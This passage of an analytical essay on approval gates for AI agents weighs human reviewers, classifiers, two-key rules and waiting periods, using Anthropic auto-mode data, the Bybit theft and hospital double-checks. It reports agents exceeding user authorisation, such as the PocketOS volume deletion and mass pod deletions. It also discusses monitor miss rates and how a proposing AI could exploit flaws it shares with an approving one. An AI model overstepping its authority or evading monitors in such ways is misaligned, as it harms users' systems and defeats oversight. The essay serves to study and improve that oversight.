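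This reply to the uninformed-approver result works under two conditions. First, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the proposer. Hossain and colleagues designed their screen around a separate recorder of what the agent did. In their tests, the monitor meant to supply this evidence detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes not see the crucial fact. Second, the approver needs a standard to compare the evidence with. The volunteers could compare it with the user's own instructions. Treaty officials can refuse any treaty that lacks an exit clause, but they have no comparable standard for a forecast that runs centuries ahead. Checkable evidence helps approvers catch more of the kinds of harm that somebody has thought to rule out.

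### Making the proposer explain

Another reply is to require the AI system to explain its proposal until the approver understands it. This helps only if good proposals come with better explanations than harmful ones. A system that can write an equally convincing case for both will raise both *a* and *h*.

Even a ban on lying doesn't solve this if the system chooses which evidence to produce. Suppose officials believe that 70% of treaties of a certain kind are bad, and will sign one only if the chance that it is bad is no more than 50%. The system picks a test that every good treaty passes, along with three in seven bad ones, and reports the results truthfully. Out of 100 treaties, 30 good and 30 bad ones pass. The officials correctly conclude that a treaty that passes has a 50% chance of being bad, so they sign all 60. If a bad treaty does as much harm as a good one does good, they are no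 better off than if they had signed none. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The officials can avoid it by choosing the tests themselves, if they know which ones to ask for.

Explanations can also make an approver's judgement worse. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included those as well, the classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the agent's explanations did alone. A version that received only the actions,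 without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Requiring an explanation is more useful if the proposer must make specific claims that someone else can check. If the PocketOS agent had been required to name the environment the volume belonged to, Railway's systems could have compared the answer with their own records and refused the deletion if the two didn't match. They could not have checked a paragraph about why the deletion was sensible against those records.

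### Deterrence

Review might also discourage people or systems from making harmful proposals. If it prevents a share *d* of harmful proposals and no good ones, and the approver passes a share *h* of the harmful ones still made, then (1 − *d*)*h* of the original harmful proposals get through. With *d* at one half, an approver who passes 90% of everything would let through 90% of the good proposals but only 45% of the original harmful ones. Deterrence can therefore make review useful even when the approver doesn't understand the proposals.

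An approver who cannot tell good proposals from harmful ones refuses both equally often, so the risk of refusal gives proposers no special reason to avoid harmful ones. Something else has to deter them, such as a signed record that lets a court assign blame later, or a mistaken belief that the approver is an expert. A contractor may fear losing a licence, but an official cannot count on an AI system to have the same fear. If developers train the system on an approver's refusals, they reward whatever that approver passes. Unless the approver can recognise good proposals, this training does not teach the system to make them.

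Penalties also come too late when a treaty's harm appears only after its drafters have died. Review can discourage good proposals too, because preparing a proposal takes effort. If it discourages good and bad proposals equally, the gate again has *a* = *h*.

### What 1,053 testers caught

Most approvers of ordinary computer commands could, in principle, tell a dangerous one from a safe one, but they may not do so in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the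 dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it allowed. The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

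With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The testers lost nothing by wrongly approving a command, while a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the planted commands were obvious. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since a tester who approves everything instantly gets to the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads.

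The experiment also measures only *h*, so an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in the same sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

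Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

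This comparison has real stakes, which the experiment lacked, but nobody assigned users to a mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm however carefully they review. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto-mode figure will be too low.

### Approval fatigue and rare harms

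Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect approver would still approve 99.9% of commands. An approval log mixes *a* and *h*, and because good proposals usually outnumber harmful ones, it is almost no help in estimating *h*.

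A company can measure *h* by planting proposals it knows are bad, as the vendor did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this routinely, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts missed plants as direct evidence that someone's judgement has declined. To measure a catch rate of around 14% to within five percentage points, a company would need about 180 planted proposals.

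Watching people over time gives better evidence of inattention. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many similar ones. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described worrying about permissions at first, then paying less attention as the requests became familiar. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports rising approval and declining scrutiny in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each did at least ten. Approval might also rise because the agents' code improved or because reviewers learned which agents to trust, but neither would explain a fall in the rate at which the testers caught obviously dangerous commands.

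Fatigue makes *h* depend on how often the approver gets requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because routine requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Anthropic's rates give a rough illustration. If a gate sends few requests and covers only 60% of harmful actions, an approver who catches 17% of those would stop about 10% of all harmful actions. A gate that covers every harmful action would stop 5% if it sent so many requests that the approver's catch rate fell to 5%.

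Even a rested approver will miss a larger share of harmful actions when they are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases they read had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the specialists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for results.

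*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets doesn't reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. For a gate, the shift means *a* and *h* tend to rise together as harmful proposals become rarer. Since most alarms about rare events are false, this habit is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. But it is a bad habit when a single miss could destroy a company, because an approver who has seen only safe proposals for months gradually becomes more willing to approve, however large *L* is.

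The rarity of bad actions may explain part of the large difference between Anthropic's testers and the people in another August experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through 18 simulated everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They saw a bad action every few prompts, described in plain language, during a task that took about 11 minutes.

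Yan's experiment also suggests that asking people for approval less often does not by itself restore their attention. Another 35 people set rules in advance, which reduced their prompts from 18 to about 11. They still approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Overreach is also milder than harm. The overreaching action people approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

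Planted errors might improve an approver's performance as well as measure it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of common targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. An approver trained this way would also wrongly block more good proposals, because the greater willingness to reject would apply to them too.

### Why plans get closer scrutiny

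Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests for individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The users and the agent are the same in both cases, so something about the request must affect the decision.

A plan describes what the agent intends in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt usually shows a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that did not show what a command would do. Users also review a plan once, before the agent starts work, while prompts interrupt them dozens of times. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. A minute spent on a plan is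 a better use of limited attention than a minute spent on one command, because it can redirect the whole task.

However, the 39% is not a catch rate, because Anthropic's figures don't separate refusals on safety grounds from rejections of safe plans by users who, for example, wanted the work done in a different order. Approving a plan also doesn't establish that each step is safe. "Remove unused storage" is a reasonable line in a plan, and the PocketOS agent treated its action as something like that. A gate should therefore present a small number of proposals for approval and describe their consequences, but still check the irreversible command itself when the agent issues it.

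### Trading wrong blocks for misses

A classifier doesn't get tired, but its designers still have to decide how readily it should refuse. Anthropic's March 2026 version has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
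|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The left column comes from 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and the right one from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The second stage cut wrong blocks by a factor of about 20, but nearly tripled the misses. Because it only reviews actions that the filter has flagged, it can release them but cannot catch anything the filter missed.

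With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The evidence that misses increased is stronger, because they also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An approver therefore has to tell whether the user wants an action as well as whether it is dangerous.

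Anthropic warned in March that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users themselves review changes to such systems. That advice is consistent with the 13.6% result if careful reviewers do much better than the average tester. A company that relies on it should test its reviewers with planted commands to see whether they are that careful.

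### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a good one is worth 1,000 in some currency, and a review costs 5 if a person does it and nothing if a classifier does. The pass rates *a* and *h* come from different datasets. For the person, *a* is the 97% approval rate in real use, assuming nearly all those prompts were safe, and *h* comes from the testers. For the classifier, *a* comes from the March figures for staff use and *h* from the August experiment.

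| | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals passed (*a*) | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Harmful proposals passed (*h*) | 0.864 | 0.11 |
| Cost per review (*c*) | 5 | 0 |
| The gate beats allowing everything if *L* is above | about 257,000 | about 4,500 |
| The gate beats a ban if *L* is below | about 1.1 million | about 9 million |

With the person as approver, wrong blocks cost about 30 per proposal and the review costs 5, so the gate has to prevent at least 35 of expected harm per proposal to break even. One in 1,000 proposals is harmful, and the gate stops 13.6% of those, so it breaks even when a harmful proposal would do about 257,000 of harm (35 divided by 0.000136). Most of the cost is lost benefit, so paying reviewers less would barely change this threshold. If agents can often recover from a wrong block by finding another way to do the job, less benefit is lost and both gates break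 even at a lower level of harm.

The classifier's approval is also stronger evidence than the person's that a proposal is harmless. The chance that a proposal is harmful is 1 in 1,000 before review, and it falls to about 1 in 1,120 if the person approves it or about 1 in 9,000 if the classifier does.

Fatigue has a large effect on the person's gate. At the 17% catch rate from early in a session, the gate is worth using once the loss reaches about 206,000. At 5%, the loss must reach about 699,000, and a ban becomes better at just over a million, so asking a tired person is the best policy for only a narrow range of losses. With the pass rates from Yan's experiment, the gate would be worth using from about 107,000. The classifier's advantage depends just as much on its inputs. With the rates that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, *a* is no higher than *h*, and no value of *L* makes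 that gate better than both of the simple policies.

If *p* and *B* stay the same, the stricter setting, which uses the fast filter alone, is better than the full two-stage classifier despite its wrong blocks once the loss from a harmful action exceeds about 778,000. A company could therefore let the second stage release routine actions that the filter blocked, but keep the filter's block on any action that could destroy its main database.

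For still larger losses, neither approver is good enough. If a harmful action would cost 100 million and a good one is still worth 1,000, a gate beats a ban only if the approver passes fewer than about 1 in 100 of the harmful proposals. The classifier passed 11 in 100, and the testers passed 86.

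## What a second key adds

When no single approver catches enough harm, the obvious remedy is a two-key requirement, under which an action goes ahead only if two separate approvers both say yes. Anthropic's classifier passed 11 in 100 dangerous commands. An equally good second approver would cut that to about 1.2 in 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. In practice, two approvers often make the same mistakes, and the value of the second key depends mainly on how often they do.

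### Two independent approvers

Suppose every approver passes 95% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones, and each decides independently. If both must agree, the probabilities multiply, so about 90% of good proposals (0.95²) and 9% of harmful ones (0.3²) go ahead. If either can release an action alone, a proposal is blocked only when both refuse it.

| Rule | Good proposals passed | Harmful proposals passed |
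|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 90% | 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 99.8% | 51% |
| Any two of three must approve | 99.3% | 22% |

Economists have studied the same choice in companies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project alone, so a project rejected by one unit can still be accepted by another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. Their later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), adds the cost of evaluation and works out the best committee size and number of votes to require. The last row of the table shows why the number of votes matters, since a two-of-three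 rule does better than a single approver on both good and bad proposals.

The best approval rule depends on the stakes. For the agent described earlier, 2% of proposals are harmful and each good action is worth $100. Compared with a lone approver, requiring a second approver to agree stops another 4.75% of all good proposals and 21% of all harmful ones. Letting the second approver overrule a refusal instead releases the same percentages. Ignoring the cost of reviews, these two changes have equal and opposite effects on net benefit, so one of them is always at least as good as keeping a lone approver. Requiring both approvals is better if a harmful action costs more than about $1,100, and accepting either approval is better if it costs less.

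When reviews cost money, the second key is harder to justify than the first, because the first approver has already prevented most of the harm. At $5 a review, the first key in this example is worth its cost if a harmful action does more than about $710 of damage, while the second is worth it only if the damage exceeds about $2,200.

A second key does not make approval more selective if the approvers cannot tell good proposals from harmful ones. If two officials each independently sign 60% of treaties, good and bad alike, then requiring both signatures would approve 36% of the good treaties and 36% of the bad ones.

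Organisations can also end up with a polyarchy by accident if an agent can take a refused request to one engineer after another until someone approves it. A gate can prevent this by sending a resubmitted request back to the person who refused it.

### One optimist among many

Sometimes several parties can each take an irreversible action without asking anyone else. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

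In their model, all the agents want what is best for everyone. Each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it positive. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty. No agent is biased, but the most optimistic one decides for the group, and larger groups tend to have more extreme optimists. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

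The model also shows how much more cautious agents should be when each can act alone. If good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, a sole agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. A two-key requirement enforces such caution without relying on agents to adjust their own thresholds. If two particular governments must both agree to an action worth −1, it has about a 2.5% chance of happening.

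Vetoes create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one agent can block an initiative, the most pessimistic one decides. Each agent has an 84% chance of approving an action worth +1, but there is only a 42% chance that five agents with vetoes all approve it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, disputes that acting alone is usually harmful and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good objection where others can undo a mistake, because failed experiments there do little harm and successful ones spread. It is weaker for irreversible actions, where one mistake can outweigh many successes. The historical record is also biased on the very worst mistakes, since nobody would be left to study it if one had happened.

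### When two approvers amount to one

Let *r* be the correlation between two approvers' decisions on harmful proposals, where 0 means that they decide independently and 1 that they always agree. If each passes a share *h* of harmful proposals, the share that both pass is

*H* = *h*² + *rh*(1 − *h*)

With *h* at 30%, the pair passes 9% of harmful proposals when *r* is 0, about 20% when *r* is 0.5, and 30% when *r* is 1, in which case the second key adds no safety.

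The same formula applies to good proposals, but there correlation helps, because approvers who agree about good proposals block fewer of them. The worst combination is a pair who make the same mistakes about harmful proposals and different mistakes about good ones. They pass 30% of the harmful proposals and only 90% of the good ones, which is worse than one approver alone. This can easily happen, because a misleading description may fool both approvers, while each occasionally refuses something harmless for a reason the other doesn't share.

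Approvers' errors can be correlated because they share information. Two officials who judge the treaty by the same AI forecast will both be misled if it is wrong, even if they never speak to each other. Shared training can have the same effect. Two engineers who learned the same system from the same manual may both be unaware that a token for managing web domains can also delete a database. Approvers can also rely on each other, with the first signing quickly because a colleague will check and the second signing because the first already has.

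Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned about effects like these when the United States was adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argued that more guards could make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, names the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument and reports a simulation that supports two of them. In common-mode error, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. In social shirking, people do less because others are on duty. In overcompensation, people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

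Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), examined the numbers behind the shirking argument. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Four are 76% effective together, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strong the shirking was, and recommended measuring it in mock attacks.

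In both versions, going from one guard to two, as a two-key gate does, is an improvement. Shirking has to be severe to cancel it. If a lone approver passes a share *h* of harmful proposals, two independent approvers do worse only when each passes more than √*h*. For example, if a lone approver catches 70% of harmful proposals, two independent approvers who each catch 46% would together stop slightly more than 70%.

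Overcompensation may be more dangerous for a gate because it changes which actions reach the approvers. A company that trusts its two signatures may give its agents access to systems it would otherwise have kept from them.

Having support can also make people braver. Bunn cites guards at American power plants who expected to be outgunned in an attack and said they would probably run. Bunn argues that a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, an official who would not dare to delay a treaty alone might do so with a colleague who had the same doubts.

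### Double-checked medicines

For decades, hospitals have used a second key by having two nurses check certain medicines before a patient gets them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. The observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

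The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1.0%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the nurses did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, such as the answer to a calculation. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that got one had 11% lower odds of an error, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher).

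This result does not rule out a moderate benefit, because only 231 doses lacked a full check. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses did so few. The clearest finding is that nearly every nurse complied with a rule requiring two checks without producing two separate judgements.

Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Checks may work better when nurses request them because they want to know the answer, rather than because a rule requires a signature. Careful nurses may also both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, so the checks may not have caused the difference.

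Other evidence also suggests a small benefit at best. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is a 29% reduction, compared with 70% if the second nurse had worked independently and caught 70% of the first one's errors. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If both results held on the same ward, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking.

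*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped before the drug reached the patient, but the nurses stopped none of them. In 14 cases, they checked the incorrect step and still did not recognise the mistake. The simulated emergencies put them under more pressure than a normal shift would.

An approver can avoid priming by reaching a decision before seeing anyone else's. For a medicine, the second nurse would calculate the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. For an AI agent's proposal, the software could hide the first vote until the second approver has voted. This takes longer than glancing at a decision and signing it, and it needs staff. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses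 do not follow the procedure.

### The Bybit theft

Approvers who never discuss a proposal can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same false information about it. On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives all had to approve what looked like a routine transfer before the money could move.

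The hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used for signing. They altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions so that it displayed a legitimate transfer, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The instruction the executives actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with the hackers' own. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised page.

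The signers had a second source of evidence in the hardware device that held the signing key. Checking the full transaction details on it could have revealed the mismatch, but they approved without doing so. Trail of Bits partly blames blind signing, in which the device does not show the transaction in a form its owner can understand. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not prevent the theft and probably did not cover Safe's web page.

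Three independent approvers who each passed 30% of harmful proposals would all approve a given harmful proposal only 2.7% of the time. At Bybit, the other two signers saw the same information that convinced the first, so even a tenth signer looking at the same page would have added almost no protection. One signer who decoded the transaction on a separate computer, with software from another source, could have stopped the theft. Two-key rules usually specify how many people must approve, but they should also specify where each approver's evidence comes from.

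### Adding a person to a classifier

Anthropic's experiment allows a direct estimate of what a human key adds to an AI key, because the 1,053 testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and the human, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so requiring human approval as well would have added about half a percentage point.

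Part of the reason is that the testers caught so little overall, but their mistakes also overlapped with the classifier's. They caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of these, and the chance of catching 6 or fewer would have been less than 1%. Presumably some of the commands looked harmless, so both missed them.

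In the earlier worked example, one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, each good proposal is worth 1,000, and the person refuses 3% of the good ones and costs 5 per review. On those figures, adding the person to the classifier costs about 35 per proposal and stops a further 0.57% of the harmful ones, so it is worth doing only if a harmful action would cost more than about 6.1 million. Above about 9.2 million, a ban is better than using both keys.

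A more careful reviewer changes the answer considerably. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreaching actions. If a reviewer caught the same share of the harmful proposals the classifier missed, and still refused only 3% of good ones, the two together would stop about 96% of harmful proposals. The human key would then be worth adding at about 530,000 and above.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier would do as well on an agent's own harmful proposals as it did on the commands planted in the study. If the approving AI shares a flaw with the proposing one, it may pass the harmful actions that flaw produces. Suppose one in ten harmful proposals comes from a shared flaw, and the classifier passes all of these while people still catch 13.6% of them. The share of harmful proposals that only the person stops rises from 0.57% to 1.9%, and the human key becomes worth adding at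 about 1.9 million. If half of the harmful proposals come from shared flaws, that threshold falls to about 490,000. A mediocre human approver can therefore be worth having when their mistakes differ from the AI's.

Some evidence suggests that an AI approver does not share all of the proposer's mistakes. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods, the units that run software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with invented attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither case involved an agent deliberately choosing actions that a similar model would approve, the situation in which shared flaws would do the most damage.

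A model from another company might make a better second key than another copy of the first model, and it would cost less than a person. But AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so the two models may make the same mistakes. A company can check by planting the same bad proposals with both models and counting how many both approve.

A human approver has two other advantages. They can call the user to ask what the user has agreed to, which the classifier has sometimes misjudged. They can also hold a physical key that no software can operate. This key protects the gate even if an attacker controls both AI systems, as long as the approver also gets information from another source.

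### Nuclear weapons and face recognition

Militaries routinely use a two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons. According to Bunn, the rule keeps two or more people present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-person version in 2004. The main danger is treachery. If one guard in 1,000 is a traitor and the roster pairs guards at random, both guards will be traitors in about one pair in a million. Traitors who can choose their partners would defeat the rule much more often.

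Each person needs little judgement under this arrangement. A guard has to recognise that a colleague is doing something forbidden, such as opening a container without orders, but does not have to decide whether the orders are wise. Requiring two officials to sign the treaty can guard against forgery in the same way, but it does not help them judge whether the treaty's forecasts are right.

The European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields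 can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check from some of the cases where it matters most.

The rule is already law, but organisations do not have to follow it until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU changed the timetable in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

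"Separately" is the most important word in the rule, and the hospital study shows how easily two checks can stop being separate. An explanatory recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers, and accepts that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not that the second person formed an opinion before learning what the first had decided.

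Even two careful verifiers may make the same mistake, because they will usually compare the same pair of images. A system that searches millions of photographs returns the closest match, so an innocent person it picks out will probably look very much like the suspect. A second verifier would add more by checking something else, such as whether that person was in the city at the time.

### What each extra veto costs

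Adding keys also blocks more good proposals. If each approver independently passes 95% of good proposals, five approvers, each with a veto, let through 77% of them, and fourteen let through fewer than half. Later approvers also stop less harm, because earlier ones have already blocked most of the harmful proposals. If each approver passes 30% of harmful proposals, adding a fifth stops another 0.6% of all harmful proposals and another 4% of all good ones.

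These figures assume that every approver honestly tries to judge the proposal. A veto holder can also hold out for payment when everyone knows the proposal is good. Suppose the treaty would be worth 100 in total to the governments involved, and nothing unless all of them sign. Each government can demand almost the whole 100, because the others would still be better off with the remainder than with no treaty. If *n* governments independently pick random demands between 0 and 100, the chance that the demands add up to 100 or less is 1/*n*!, which is 1 in 2 for two governments and 1 in 120 for five. Real negotiators can lower their demands after a failure, so the treaty may be delayed for years rather than lost.

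Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union often vetoed applications for UN membership in the early years of the Security Council. In 1955 it accepted a group of applicants that the West supported, in a package that also admitted its own allies.

A veto holder can extract concessions because nobody can proceed without their approval. A rule that accepts any two approvals out of three weakens this power, because the proposer can turn to the other two approvers. Another option is to give the keys to people who gain nothing from the outcome, as a company can do when its own staff approve database deletions. But every government has a stake in a permanent treaty, and removing one government's veto would let the others bind it forever without its consent.

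## What a waiting period buys

Adding approvers does little when they all rely on the same misleading evidence, so some rules add time instead. A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between proposing an action and executing it. The delay helps only if somebody learns something or has second thoughts before it ends, and can still stop the action. It also holds up good actions, including repairs.

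### Three kinds of delay

The strictest design is a delay followed by a fresh approval. For example, an engineer might ask on Monday to delete a database, and someone would have to approve it on Wednesday before the deletion runs. If everyone forgets the request, the database is not deleted, so this is still a default-deny gate.

An objection window lets an action go ahead unless someone objects in time, as with Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. US drug trials work the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which stops the trial. The agency can also let the trial start sooner. The trial could begin on day 30 even if no reviewer had opened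 the application. The FDA has written that the process gives reviewers little time to decide.

This default is easier to accept because participants normally have to consent and the FDA can halt a trial that is already running. The default changes for trials that use an exception from informed consent, for example to study emergency treatment of unconscious patients. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)*, such a trial may not begin without the FDA's written authorisation. The agency still has 30 days to answer, but if it doesn't, the trial cannot start.

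An expiring approval gives the agent a limited time to act. For example, if an engineer approves the deletion of a storage volume at noon, the agent might have until one o'clock to delete it before it has to ask again. The time limit protects against changes in the facts without slowing the action down. By next month, the same volume may hold a customer's live data.

| Design | What happens if nobody does anything |
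|---|---|
| Delay, then a fresh approval | The action never happens |
| Objection window | The action goes ahead when the window closes |
| Expiring approval | The approval lapses, and the system has to ask again |

The choice between the first two designs matters most when reviewers leave many proposals unread.

### The value of finding out

Waiting has option value if people may learn something useful before they have to choose. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it undisturbed. A planner who leaves a canyon alone can still dam it later, but flooding it is permanent. Comparing only the average benefits of the two choices ignores this difference and so favours building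 too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

Suppose an irreversible action yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −300 with probability 0.1, and a delay shrinks either outcome by a tenth. Acting now is worth 90 − 30 = 60. If the approver will learn during the wait which outcome the action would have, they can go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they will learn nothing, waiting just postpones the same gamble and is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. With a chance *q* of learning the outcome, waiting is worth 54 + 27*q*, which is more than acting now only if *q* is above about 22%.

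More generally, let *V* be the value of acting now, *p* the chance of harm, *L* the loss if harm occurs, and *k* the share of the value that survives the delay. If *V* is positive, waiting pays when

*q* > (1 − *k*)*V* / (*kpL*)

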